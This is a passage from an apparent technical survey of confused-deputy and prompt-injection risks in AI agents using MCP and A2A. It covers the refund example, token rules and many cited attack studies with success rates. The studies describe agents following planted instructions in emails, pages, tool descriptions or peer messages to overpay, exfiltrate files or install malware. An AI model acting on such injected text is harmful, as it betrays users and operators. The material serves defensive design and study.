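But their language also has functions that accept untrusted calls and then change trusted data. Ren and colleagues consider these dangerous but "indispensable", because an operating system must let untrusted applications affect its protected state. A model that has just read a stranger's email would be an untrusted caller under such rules, so any payment function it could use would have to be one of these exceptions.

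### The refund under both clauses

In the refund example, the protected location is B's record of what the shop pays on order 81. The customer is the adversary, and the email takes the place of the adversary's code. A would have requested $40 in response to an ordinary complaint, but it requests $120 because of the planted instruction, so clause 1 fails. The customer has no token for B and could not have made the payment alone, so clause 2 also fails. The $120 payment is therefore a confused-deputy attack. It is a value attack, because A already had its token and the email supplied only the amount.

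The correct $40 refund fails both clauses too if the shop would have paid nothing without a complaint. The email caused a payment that the customer had no authority to make. The shop wants customers to have this influence, so it has to endorse some step between the email and the payment.

If the shop endorses A's whole decision, neither the $40 payment nor the $120 one meets the definition. A better choice is to endorse a small conventional program that takes the refund amount from the shop's ledger. The only message it accepts from A is that order 81 qualifies for a refund. The email can then affect whether the shop pays the $40, but not the amount.

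Gallo proposes a different definition. An action may use only the authority of the request that caused it, and a deputy is confused if it adds authority of its own. Whether the refund involves a confused deputy depends on what counts as the request. If the request is the shop's approval, the $120 is within the $200 limit and there is no confused deputy. If the email is also a cause, Gallo's ordinary rule allows only the authority that the approval and the email share. The email has none, so even the $40 refund is not allowed unless the system includes an explicit, authorized step that combines the two. Such a step would serve much the same purpose as an endorsement.

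### Why narrower tokens are not enough

Rajani and colleagues proved their results for a small conventional programming language. The following argument applies their definition to agents and is an inference, not one of their theorems.

1. A useful agent has its permissions before it reads the text that might mislead it.
2. The model decides what to do after reading the text. An adversary who influences the arguments of a call carries out a value attack, and one who influences whether the model makes the call, or which call it makes, exerts influence through a branch.
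3. A narrower token removes some of the model's options. If the text can still affect which remaining option the model takes, and the adversary could not bring about the result alone, both clauses fail.

A model steered by text is therefore usually like a deputy that already holds the reference. Narrower tokens alone cannot prevent confused-deputy attacks on it unless they leave nothing protected that the text can influence. Rajani and colleagues proved that capabilities are enough to prevent these attacks under a similar restriction, but tokens that narrow would leave A unable to issue refunds.

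A model may respond differently to the same email each time, so when the deputy is a model, clause 1 has to compare the probabilities of outcomes instead of single outcomes. The argument still holds, because an email that raises the chance of a $120 request from one in a thousand to one in three has plainly influenced the result.

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to build agents, and found this gap in all three. Each can restrict which tools a model may call, but by default none checks the values in each call against a policy and refuses calls that fail. In a demonstration with a simulated merchant, LangChain's default path accepted a call that changed the merchant's payout account to an attacker's.

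Mellafe Zuvic's checker, ScopeGate, refused the same call because the account was not on the operator's list. This works because the operator knows the right account in advance. For refunds, ScopeGate checks the amount against a ceiling, much as B does, so it would also allow the $120 request.

### What a per-task capability still prevents

The two clauses test for influence, not loss, so a permission can fail them and still be safe enough. With an approval for exactly $40, the shop technically still has a confused deputy, because the email may affect whether A requests the payment, but the shop can no longer overpay. A narrow permission is useful whenever every action it allows is acceptable.

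Narrow permissions work best when the adversary tries to name a resource, as in Hardy's case. In *DelegateGuard*, Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) built a system that gives each agent a grant for one task. The grant lists the purpose, the kinds of data, the operations and the permitted destinations. An agent may pass a narrower grant to another agent, and canceling a grant also cancels every grant derived from it.

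In a test with the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, attacks caused leaks in 38 of 45 runs without the system and in 9 of 45 with it. The agents still completed all 45 tasks in the runs without an attack. All 9 leaks were in code review, where the task required the agent to post comments that outsiders could read. The grant had to allow these comments, so a misled agent could put a secret in one.

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that this limit applies to any monitor that ignores the content and volume of what an agent sends. Such a monitor makes the same decision about a harmless comment and an otherwise identical one that contains a secret. If it permits the harmless comment at a destination outsiders can read, it must also permit the leak. This result concerns secrecy, while Rajani and colleagues study writing, but the reason is similar in that permission to use a destination does not determine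 what the agent may put there.

In the same study, grants also stopped all five attempts to act after the user had canceled the task and all five attempts to send the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination. A fixed list of permitted destinations allowed all ten. But the protection depends on whoever writes the grants. When the researchers added one unnecessary external destination, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded.

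Some designs combine narrow permissions with a check on where arguments came from. Suresh and Gao (2026) argue in *AGENTCAP* that limiting the operation is not enough when an attacker controls its arguments. Their system issues a short-lived token for each call and requires sensitive arguments, such as a payment's recipient, to be supported by a trusted source. On AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt-injection tests, the share of successful attacks fell from 45.63 to 5.09 percent with GPT-4o and from 33.23 percent to zero with GPT-5.4. The attacks that still worked on GPT-4o sought only a text reply, used an argument the policy did not cover, or arrived through a field the policy had not labeled.

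Suresh and Gao leave attackers who adapt to the system for future work, but the refund example suggests one way such attackers might succeed. If the shop's policy covers the refund amount and treats the ledger as trusted, the check rejects a $120 figure that appears only in the email. But if the trusted records list both the $40 owed and the order's full price of $120, the check accepts either number, because both have trusted support. The attacker then only needs an email that leads A to pick the wrong one, which is influence through a branch.

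## Which confused-deputy problems token rules solve

The confused deputy in MCP's official documents is usually a server that stands between clients and an outside service, with no model involved. Rules about tokens and consent can fix that problem because ordinary software can check every fact the fix depends on. These rules help much less when the deputy is a model that has just read a customer's email.

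### A proxy server that reuses consent

An MCP proxy server gives many clients access to one outside service, such as a file store. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a case in which the proxy uses a single fixed client ID with the file store, whichever client is making the request. When a user first connects through the proxy, the file store's authorization server requests consent and sets a cookie in the user's browser so that it can skip this step later.

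This becomes dangerous if the proxy also lets any new client register itself. An attacker can register a client and get the user to open a link that starts a new authorization request. The authorization server finds the cookie for the proxy's ID and skips the consent screen. The proxy then sends its authorization code to the attacker's client, which exchanges it for a token. The attacker can now reach the user's files through the proxy without the user's consent.

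As with Hardy's compiler, the deputy has authority from one party and uses it for another. The user consented while using one client, but the cookie ties that consent to the ID that all the proxy's clients share.

The attack needs a fixed ID, open registration, remembered consent and a proxy that doesn't ask for consent itself. MCP's rules remove the last condition by requiring the proxy to keep a list of the clients each user has approved and check it before contacting the outside service. If a client isn't on the list, the proxy must show a consent page with the client's name, the permissions it wants and the address that will receive the tokens. The proxy must also refuse any request whose return address differs from the one the client registered.

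The proxy keeps a record of which clients each user has approved, so it can check for approval without interpreting anyone's text. A proxy that follows these rules is no longer this kind of confused deputy.

### Tokens that reach the wrong service

Another mistake, token passthrough, occurs when an MCP server accepts a token that its client obtained for another service and forwards it to that service. The other service's logs may then attribute the request to the wrong party. The MCP server may also be unable to tell its clients apart, and someone with a stolen token can use the server as a relay for taking data. MCP therefore requires the audience check and also bans forwarding these tokens. A server that calls an outside service needs a separate token from that service's authorization server.

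Both rules depend on tokens that specify where they are valid. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig) defines the parameter a client uses to name the service it wants to call. The authorization server can then write that service into the token as its audience.

Campbell and colleagues encourage clients to name only one service per token, because a token for two services carries all its scopes at both. A client that wants calendar access at one service and contacts access at another would get both kinds of access at both services, and either service could use the token at the other. Where several companies share a host, the address the client names should include the part that identifies the company. Otherwise, one company's token might work on another company's data.

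Some authorization servers ignore the resource parameter and issue an unrestricted token, and the client has no standard way to find out, according to the IETF draft standard *Resource Token Response Parameter* (2025). MCP servers must still verify that a token is meant for them, so a compliant server should refuse an unrestricted one. The remaining danger is that services outside MCP may accept it.

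### Scopes that grow during use

Under MCP's guidance on scopes, a client first requests low-risk permissions, such as reading, and asks for more only when a call needs them. This limits what a thief can do with a stolen token and, as long as the token's permissions stay narrow, what a misled model can do.

Tokens tend to accumulate permissions. Under the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules, a client that needs a new scope should also request its old ones again, so that it keeps the permissions it needs for other work. An agent that reads orders in the morning and issues one refund at noon may therefore have both permissions all afternoon. If a server doesn't specify a scope at the start, the client should request every scope the server lists.

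An injected instruction might lead a user to widen an agent's permissions. Suppose planted text leads an agent to propose a call that its token doesn't cover. The server refuses and names the missing scope, and the client asks the user to grant it. The user sees a request for a type of permission, which may look reasonable for the task, but not the text that caused the request. This is an inference from the rules, not a reported attack.

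According to MCP's guidance, it is also a mistake to treat the scopes in a token as sufficient, without any authorization logic on the server. This applies to every token rule in this section. For example, a scope for refunds allows a client to request refunds in general, but the server still has to decide whether to pay a particular one.

### What the July 2026 revision changed

The July 28, 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol is best known for removing sessions, but it also changed several authorization rules. The protocol's *Key Changes* and the maintainers' announcement describe the main ones.

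- Clients must check who issued an authorization code. A client deals with many authorization servers over time, and an attacker who runs one of them may try to obtain a code that an honest server issued. The client now records which server it is using and compares that record with the issuer named in the response.
- Clients must store their credentials separately for each authorization server and never reuse them at another.
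- Open registration, one of the conditions for the proxy attack, is now deprecated. Clients are to publish a description of themselves at a web address instead. The old method still works, so proxies that support it still need their own consent checks.
- Each web request must carry the name of the tool in a header. A gateway, which is a checkpoint on the network between client and server, can use the header to allow or block a call without reading the rest of the message.
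- A server can answer a call by asking for more input, such as the user's confirmation. The client then repeats the call with the answer attached.

*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, an article for the Agentic AI Foundation (Dissanayaka, 2026), overstates the release's effect when it says that fixes for confused-deputy failures are now "non-negotiable requirements". Authorization is still optional in MCP. Authorization servers should include their identifier in their responses but don't yet have to, and if a server neither does so nor advertises that it will, the client proceeds without checking which server responded. The rule that clients must name the service they want a token for was already in the June 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

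The changes improve the handling of tokens, but none of them checks a proposed action against what the user wanted. The headers come closest, because a server may mark individual arguments for copying into them if the arguments are text, whole numbers or true-or-false values. Agent B could mark the refund amount in cents, and a gateway could then enforce a ceiling on it. That ceiling would only duplicate the $200 limit, so the $120 request would still pass.

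### Whether the revision moves security to developers

In the VentureBeat article *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026) argues that the revision "shifts enforcement from the protocol to your endpoints and developers". The main example is the handle, an explicit reference that servers now use instead of sessions. A handle might be the ID of a shopping cart, which the model passes back with every item it adds.

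Handles appear in the conversation, so injected text can supply one or cause the model to reveal one. The company Backslash Security notes that the old session ID never appeared in the conversation. Kale concludes that a handle planted or read through prompt injection is "a valid credential".

On a server that authenticates its callers, having a handle shouldn't be enough to gain access. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) calls a handle on such a server "a name, not a capability" and advises the server to check the caller's permission on every call. Separate security guidance forbids treating possession of a handle as proof of identity. An attacker who copies a cart's handle but has no token for its owner's account should therefore get no access to the cart.

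Kale's description does fit servers without authentication, where anyone who has the handle can use it. MCP's advice for those servers is to make handles hard to guess and let them expire, which doesn't help if the model reveals one. Kale cites an April 2026 scan that found 12,520 MCP services on the public internet, but the count doesn't measure how many rely on handles for security.

Treating the handle as a name also has a drawback that the argument about stolen credentials doesn't cover. Miller and colleagues attributed confused deputies to systems where names and permissions travel separately, and here the handle supplies the name while the token supplies the permission. Suppose a user has two open carts, one personal and one for work. A planted instruction could lead the agent to put an item in the wrong cart, and the server would allow it because both handles belong to the user.

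Kale is right that developers have more to do. They must tie each handle to a user themselves, and a server has a serious vulnerability if they don't. But the claim that the revision moves enforcement away from the protocol is only partly true. MCP requires a token on every request to a server that uses authorization, and the new headers make some calls easier to inspect on the network. The old sessions also never checked whether the user wanted an action, so the revision could not have removed that check.

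### Recording who acts for whom

Many requests pass through more than one party. When agent A contacts B on behalf of an employee, B may need to know about both A and the employee. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a way to exchange a token for one that suits the next service, and distinguishes two kinds of result.

With impersonation, the new token identifies only the employee, so B cannot tell A from the employee and will record the refund as made by the employee, who may never have seen the request. With delegation, the token identifies the employee as the person represented and A as the current actor. B can then apply a rule such as "employees may refund up to $500, but agents acting for them only $200".

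A token can also list earlier actors. If A passes the job to a helper agent that then contacts B, the token lists the helper as the current actor and A as an earlier one. But Jones and colleagues call earlier actors "informational only" and don't allow B to use them in access decisions. B would therefore violate the standard if it refused a refund because the request passed through an agent that reads customer email. Even if B could apply such a rule, it would detect only A's involvement. The customer never held a token, so the list doesn't show the customer's influence.

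The standard also leaves gaps in how systems record the chain. It has no common rules for extending and validating the chain, so Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) propose some in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. McGuinness (2026) finds in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards represent the acting party inconsistently across token types. Both documents are drafts. If adopted, they would make it easier to establish which agents handled a request, which matters after a loss and in protocols such as A2A that drop the original user's identity between steps.

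### Authority that can only shrink

The token exchange standard lets the authorization server decide whether to issue a narrower token. A stricter design guarantees attenuation, which means a party can narrow authority before passing it on but never widen it. Macaroons, tokens that researchers at Google introduced in 2014, enforce this with a chain of keyed codes.

Let MAC(k, t) be a short code that only someone with the key k can compute for the text t. B, which will later check the token, chooses a secret key k and an identifier, and computes the first code. Each restriction, called a caveat, then uses the previous code as its key:

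s₀ = MAC(k, identifier)
s₁ = MAC(s₀, "order 81 only")
s₂ = MAC(s₁, "at most $200")

The token consists of the identifier, the two caveats and the last code, s₂. Anyone who holds it can add a third caveat without contacting B, by computing MAC(s₂, "at most $50") and replacing s₂ with the result. But the holder would need s₁ to remove the $200 limit, and nobody can work backward from s₂ to find it. B knows k, so it can recompute the chain, compare the last code with the one in the token, and check that the request satisfies every caveat.

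A caveat restricts whoever receives the token after the caveat is added, but not the agent that added it. If A adds the $50 limit and hands the token to a helper agent, the helper can't request $120, even if an injection has taken control of it. But A still has its copy with the $200 limit, and if an injection takes control of A, A can use that copy or pass it on without the new caveat.

The order of events therefore matters more than the cryptography. If a conventional program looks up the debt and adds the caveat "exactly $40" to the token before A receives it, B will refuse a request for $120. If A chooses the caveat after reading the email, the email can influence the caveat too.

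### The rules applied to the refund

For each rule, the table shows a bad request that the rule would stop in the refund example, assuming every party follows the rules. B acts as an MCP server here.

| Rule | A request it stops | Why the injected $120 request passes |
|---|---|---|
| Consent for each client | One from a client that the shop never approved | The shop approved A |
| Audience check and ban on forwarding | One in which the shop's calendar service reuses a token that A sent it | A uses its own token, and the token is for B |
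| Issuer check | One from an attacker who tricked A's client into giving up its authorization code | A obtained its token from the right server |
| Narrow scope | One with a token that only permits reading orders | A's job includes refunds, so its token covers them |
| Delegation record | One from an agent that may not act for this employee | The token correctly names the employee and A |
| Attenuation | One for $250, or for order 82 | The request is for $120 on order 81 |

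Every check in the table tests a fact that was settled before A opened the email. To stop the $120 request, B must check a value that the model set afterward.

### A medical assistant with the check in the wrong place

A demonstration by the security company Quarkslab shows what such a check can do. Its researchers built a small medical application in which patients could ask an assistant about their records. The assistant ran on Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, and had a tool that returned the patient history for any patient number the model gave it.

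The researchers logged in as patient 1 and tried four arrangements.

1. With a loose standing prompt, they asked for another patient's history by number and received it.
2. They added a line to the prompt that limited the assistant to the logged-in patient. The same request failed.
3. They kept the stricter prompt but gave the assistant a web page containing a planted instruction. The assistant retrieved the other patient's record again.
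4. They changed the tool so that it compared the requested number with the logged-in user, and went back to the loose prompt. The planted instruction no longer worked.

With the stricter prompt, the model still decided who could see which record. The problem only looked solved because the researchers' first test stopped succeeding. The fourth arrangement moved the access decision into ordinary code. Quarkslab also describes a shorter fix in which the tool takes no patient number and always returns the logged-in user's record, so the model doesn't choose which record to retrieve.

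The demonstration uses one purpose-built application, and the researchers report no success rates. A current model might well ignore the planted instruction, so the demonstration is poor evidence of how often injections succeed today. It is more useful for deciding where to put the check, because the repaired tool resisted the attack even with an old model and a weak prompt.

The repair works because the application already has the logged-in patient's identity and each patient may see only one record. An assistant used by a doctor would be harder to protect because the doctor may open hundreds of records. Checking requests against the doctor's login would allow access to all of them, including one named in a planted instruction. The tool would need to check another fact, such as which patient has an appointment at that moment. For refunds, the equivalent fact is the $40 in the shop's ledger.

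### What a person's approval covers

When no record contains the right answer, a person may have to decide. The Model Context Protocol recommends, but doesn't require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that applications show the call's inputs before sending it. It doesn't prescribe how an application should ask the person.

A server can also request confirmation during a call. Supabase, a database company, plans to do this before its tools create a project that costs money or run a query that deletes data. But the answer reaches the server through the client, so the server has to rely on the host to ask a person rather than let the model answer.

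The protection an approval gives depends on what the system ties it to. Suppose A tells a supervisor, "Customer reports damaged goods on order 81. Approve refund?" and the supervisor agrees. If the system ties the approval to this summary, A can fill in any amount up to the limit. If it ties the approval to the exact call instead, B will accept only the amount the supervisor saw, so an injected A can't show $40 and then send $120.

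It can still show $120 and send $120. The supervisor sees a plausible amount and a reason that A wrote, perhaps with wording from the customer's email. Nothing on the screen shows that the shop owes only $40. The supervisor needs to see that number, taken from the ledger and displayed by software that A doesn't control.

*Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that does not trust the model's own account of its calls. The model must state the purpose, resource, expected effect and risk of each call in a fixed form, and the server compares these statements with facts it holds independently. The server refuses the call if it finds a contradiction and sends uncertain cases to human review. Even a good explanation can never give the agent more authority than it already had. The server must check an approved draft again before it runs, because the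 facts may have changed while it waited.

In 136 test scenarios that the researchers wrote themselves, the system let through none of the 96 calls with serious contradictions. This shows that the software follows its specification, but it is little evidence of how the software would handle attacks its designers didn't think of. The researchers tested only the creation of drafts, not the step from an approval to an action.

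Kale proposes something similar in SC Media's *After the identity fix*. Software outside the model signs a record of the user's request and the operation it calls for, and the tool refuses calls for any other operation. High-impact actions also take two steps, so an agent can draft a change but a separate tool has to carry it out. This would stop an agent asked to summarize a document from resetting a password, but it wouldn't stop the $120 refund, because refunds are part of A's job and the operation matches. Kale argues that the second step is safe because it checks the state of the session, which can't be confused as a model can. But the session may hold a draft whose amount came from the email, and checking that the draft is recent doesn't verify the amount.

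People also get tired of being asked for approval. If one refund request in a thousand results from an injection, a supervisor who reviews them all has to approve 999 correct requests for each one that needs stopping, and is unlikely to read the last as carefully as the first. MCP's guidance warns that users decline consent screens that list too many permissions, but gives no figures. Narrow scopes increase the number of prompts, since each new permission can mean another interruption. The guidance therefore recommends that servers request related scopes together, which makes each request broader but interrupts the user less often.

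Automatic checks can reduce reviewers' workload. In a small test by Zhu and Wang based on AgentDojo, existing controls already kept all 12 attack proposals from running automatically, and the new check refused them outright, so no one had to review them. The shop could also avoid reviewing correct requests by letting B pay without asking whenever the amount matches the ledger, and sending only the mismatches to a supervisor. The $120 request would then be one of the few the supervisor sees, with the $40 displayed next to it.

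## Instructions that arrive from authorized tools and agents

The customer in the refund example is a stranger to the shop, but much of what an agent reads comes from sources someone chose to connect, such as a tool the user installed or a peer agent with its own credentials. An injection can arrive through any of them. The source is authenticated and allowed to send content, but the model follows part of that content as a command.

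### Malicious, hijacked and honest sources

A malicious source writes the harmful instruction itself, which is easy for an MCP server because the model reads every tool's description. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) explains that a hostile server can hide instructions in these descriptions, which reach the model before it calls any of the server's tools. The model may then follow these instructions using another server's tools.

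Agent cards in A2A also influence models. Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, had two models choose an agent for 106 flight bookings. When one agent's card had a favorable description and a rival's had an unfavorable one, the models chose the first agent about 98 percent of the time. A malicious agent can therefore attract work without giving any instruction. Signing the card doesn't prevent this, because a signature proves only who published the card.

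A hijacked source is an honest agent following an instruction that someone else injected. In the refund example, A is a hijacked source when it follows the customer's email and asks B for $120.

An honest relay passes on text without following any instructions in it. Suppose agent A asks agent B to look up order 81 and attaches the customer's email for reference. If the email contains a planted instruction to pay $120 and B's model mistakes it for part of A's request, B may make the payment even though A did nothing wrong. Search tools, mail servers and databases are usually honest relays.

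The credentials are valid in all of these cases, so B can't use them to tell which case it is facing, and each case needs a different response. Revoking a malicious server's access solves the problem. Revoking a hijacked agent's access limits the damage, but the operator also has to find the text that hijacked it, because the next agent to read that text may follow it too. Revoking an honest relay's access achieves little, since another tool would deliver the same page.

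### A web page, a local file and two servers

*Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025), from the security company Snyk, describes a demonstration with an honest relay. Snyk's researchers built an agent on GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model, and connected it to two MCP servers, one that fetched web pages and one that converted web pages and local files to Markdown, a simple text format.

The user asked the agent to fetch a page that contained hidden text from an attacker. After reading the page, the model made two calls the user had not requested. It read a local file through the converter, then used the fetching tool to send its contents to the attacker's address. The agent did not ask the user to confirm either call.

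Every message in this exchange was well formed. The fetching server returned the page the user wanted, the converter received an ordinary file path, and the last call was an ordinary web request. Neither server accessed the other directly; the model passed the file's contents between them.

The case also involves a software bug, because the converter would open any file its process could read. Snyk reported this as a vulnerability, and the maintainers fixed it. Limiting the converter to one folder would have protected the rest of the machine. But if the user had chosen a folder of contracts for the agent to work on, the same hidden text could have led the agent to send those contracts out, even with all the software working correctly.

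### A condition on combinations of permissions

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker can influence
- a way to communicate with the outside.

The condition applies to an agent's whole set of tools. Write P, U and X for the three capabilities, and let c(t) be the ones that tool t provides. An agent with tools t₁ to tₙ is exposed if

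c(t₁) ∪ c(t₂) ∪ … ∪ c(tₙ) = {P, U, X}

In Snyk's demonstration, the fetching tool provided U and X, because it could read an attacker's page and send data in a web request. The converter provided P. Neither tool had all three, so a reviewer who examined the servers one at a time could reasonably have approved both. A tool that is safe in one agent can give another agent the last of the three, much as Tymshare's compiler became dangerous only when it received its license.

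A single server can also meet the condition. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which could read public bug reports that anyone may file, read private code, and propose changes that outsiders could see. But his main concern about MCP is that it encourages users to mix tools from different makers. A vendor can fix a leak in its own product, but it can't control which other tools a user connects.

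Removing any one capability prevents the theft, and the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to restrict. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached individual ChatGPT users in June 2026, limits outgoing network requests with fixed rules that don't depend on a model's judgment. Willison welcomed it, but inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker.

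Fixed rules can still allow data to leak. In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor found such a gap in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that could contact only an approved list of domains. The list included Anthropic's own domain, and the rule did not check whose account received files sent there, so an injected instruction could lead the agent to upload files to the attacker's account.

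Willison's condition concerns data theft, so an agent that doesn't meet it can still misuse other permissions. The $120 refund, for example, requires only untrusted text and the authority to issue refunds, and no private data leaves the shop.

### How data becomes a request on the way

An agent can also turn untrusted data into a trusted request without being hijacked. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) showed this with agents that already had a strong defense, called CaMeL. In CaMeL, a planning model writes a short program of tool calls without seeing untrusted text, and a second model reads that text but can't call tools. Planted text may alter the contents of a result, but it can't add a step to the program.

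The researchers connected three such agents, all running on GPT-5.2. A user asked the main agent to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants. One entry in the applicant database contained a planted instruction.

1. The main agent asked a database agent for the records and received them, with the planted text included. Neither agent's planner saw the contents.
2. The main agent had its reading model summarize the records, then inserted the summary into a message to a notification agent.
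3. The notification agent treated the main agent as its user, so its planner read the whole message as a trusted request. It sent the Slack message and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

The first two agents produced the same programs with and without the planted text, so the attacker had not hijacked either of them. The text became an instruction only when the main agent placed it in a message to another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Authenticating the message would not have helped, because the main agent did send it, including the copied text.

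Their repair gives each message two parts, an instruction that the receiving planner reads and a set of values that it doesn't. Software outside the models refuses any message whose instruction depends on a tool's output. The researchers tried 949 attacks on each of five models. Averaged over the models, 12.9 percent succeeded with no defense, 0.2 percent when each agent had only CaMeL, and none with the two-part messages. Boundary laundering accounted for every attack that got past CaMeL alone.

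### Whether authentication can make things worse

Authentication keeps out messages that outsiders forge. It could still increase the total harm if a model treats a known sender as entitled to give orders. Suppose outsiders send f forged instructions and authenticated peers send h harmful ones. The model follows a harmful instruction at rate u if it doesn't know the sender and at rate v if it does. Without authentication, it follows u · (f + h) of them. With authentication, it never reads the forgeries and follows v · h. Authentication makes things worse when

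v · h > u · (f + h)

Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that a model obeys 10 percent of harmful messages when senders are not authenticated (u) and 50 percent when they are (v). With ten forgeries and one harmful message from a peer, authentication blocks the forgeries and reduces the expected number of harmful actions from 1.1 to 0.5. With two of each, it raises the number from 0.4 to 1. The increase in the second case occurs because v is larger than u, so the value of authentication depends partly on whether models really are more obedient to senders they know.

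*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, July 2025) tested whether 18 models with command-line access could be made to install malicious software. Seventeen complied when the request came directly in a prompt, 15 when it came in a poisoned document, and all 18 when it came from a peer agent, including models that had refused the same request by the other routes. These figures count models, so they don't mean that every attempt succeeded. The study did not compare authenticated peers with unauthenticated ones.

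*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing authentication itself. The models received a claim they couldn't verify, such as that a manager had approved an expense, and could either act on it or take a safer step. When the claim came with authenticated delegation, Claude Sonnet 5 acted on false claims 33 to 42 percentage points more often, and Nemotron 3 Super 33 to 38 points more often. Both models also acted on true claims more often, by about the same amount, so they became more willing to act but no better at telling true claims from false ones.

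That treatment combined a verified identity with a grant of authority. In a separate test on 60 other tasks, a verified identity alone did not make the models more willing to act on false claims. Claude Sonnet 5 stayed at zero. Llama 4 Maverick stayed at 98 percent, which left little room for an increase. Nemotron fell from 50 percent to zero, but harmless extra details about the message raised it to 83 percent, so its response is hard to interpret. The evidence supports a worry about stated authority rather than authentication in general, because models act more readily when they read that a sender has authority. A host that describes every authenticated peer this way may therefore raise v.

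A host can also use the sender's identity as a reason for caution. *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) tested this with an attacking agent that held a valid A2A credential and asked its target to install a tool that would give the attacker access. The table shows how often the target's model complied at least partly when the host program was OpenClaw or Claude Code. Each cell covers 100 runs spread over five Chinese models.

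| What the model reads with the message | OpenClaw | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 84% | 74% |
| A note that the message came over A2A | 69% | 42% |
| The peer's identity and a warning that the message is untrusted | 28% | 13% |
| The same warning, with the attacker posing as the local user | 23% | 52% |

Even the plain note helped, and the warning helped far more. But a label is only text, which an attacker can also write. When the attacker posed as the local user, much of the benefit disappeared in Claude Code, though not in OpenClaw. Han did not test cryptographic authentication, which would let the host reliably reject such a claim.

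In further tests with one DeepSeek model, the rate rose from 40 to 81 percent when the agent's memory showed that an earlier task of the same kind had succeeded, and fell to 6 percent when it showed that the task had failed. An agent that has followed a bad request once may therefore be easier to mislead again.

Warnings can block legitimate requests when a channel exists for delegation. If B treated every message from A as untrusted information, it would never pay a refund. B needs a narrower rule, under which A may request refunds within its grant and nothing else in A's message counts as a request. Ordinary code can enforce this rule if the request arrives in fixed fields and any attached text does not affect the decision.

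### Attacks over MCP and direct connections

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, tested whether the MCP connection standard itself affects how often attacks succeed. They ran 847 attack scenarios on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, with five MCP servers. For comparison, they used the same planted text with equivalent tools connected by direct function calls. Attacks succeeded 52.8 percent of the time with MCP and 26.4 percent of the time with direct calls.

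The abstract gives the increase as 23 to 41 percent, but the detailed results range more widely. Attack success rose by 16.6 percentage points for instructions in data that a server offers, by 23.7 points for instructions in tool results, and by 41.6 points for attacks that spread from one server to another.

Some of the increase may come from how Maloyan and Namiot built the two versions rather than from MCP itself. They attribute it to the lack of isolation and of reliable labels for where text came from, but direct calls don't supply these either unless a developer adds them. A host that uses direct calls also usually puts every tool's results into one stream, and the model reads that text rather than the protocol's messages. They also studied MCP as it stood in December 2024.

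Their results on combinations of servers are more informative. Attacks succeeded 47.8 percent of the time when the compromised server was the only one, and 78.3 percent of the time when it was one of five. This fits Willison's argument, since each added server gives a misled model more permissions to combine.

Separating the servers reduced the danger but also made the agent less useful. For attacks that spread between servers, the researchers compared three policies.

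| Policy for data passing between servers | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Ask the user first | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Never allow it | 8.7% | 61.8% |

A standing instruction to the model to ask before passing data between servers reduced attacks only to 47.2 percent.

### Attacks that spread between agents

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, built a system of six agents that analyzed financial documents. They tested 14 kinds of attack, with 50 planted texts each, on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Instructions in tool outputs succeeded 43 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for attacks through messages between agents and 28 percent for attacks that spread through the coordinating agent. These rates overstate the average danger because Paul and Nandy reported the highest rate among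 the three models and revised planted texts that failed in early rounds.

They also report that signing the agents' messages reduced the 31 percent to 2.8 percent, since an attacker can't forge a signature by injecting text. That would explain the result for messages from an impostor, but in the attack they call response poisoning, a compromised agent puts instructions in its own output. If that agent's software signs whatever it sends, as A's does in the refund example, the signature will be valid. Paul and Nandy also attach a record of which agents contributed to each message. This might help, but they don't explain how a receiver uses the record to reject a message that a hijacked agent has properly signed.

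Qiao and colleagues ran smaller trials in which a main agent had several helpers, all running on the small model Llama 3 8B. They tried to get a secret or a protected file through the main agent. Across seven trials of five attempts each, 11 of the 35 attempts succeeded, including two in a control trial that simply asked for the file. One wording succeeded all five times, while three trials had no successes. Because the requests came in through the main agent, the trials tested how instructions pass down a chain of agents, not how an agent treats a hostile peer. Five attempts per trial are also too few to estimate a success rate.

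### A label that changes what an agent shares

Data can pass too freely between tools and peer agents even without an attack. Other researchers have examined combinations of MCP and A2A with formal models. In *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration*, Mahapatra (2026) instead measured how real language models behave. An agent read a customer record over MCP, then decided whether to message a remote agent over A2A. Its standing policy forbade sending sensitive content unless the user or the task explicitly authorized it.

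Each of ten records had three versions, which were marked public in a header, marked confidential in a header, and without a header. The customer's details were identical in all three. Each of four models received every version four times, for 480 trials in all. The table shows, for each model and version, in how many of 40 trials the model sent a message that contained at least one of the customer's details word for word. In many of the other trials, the model sent nothing.

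| Model | Confidential | No header | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 5 | 37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 0 | 10 |
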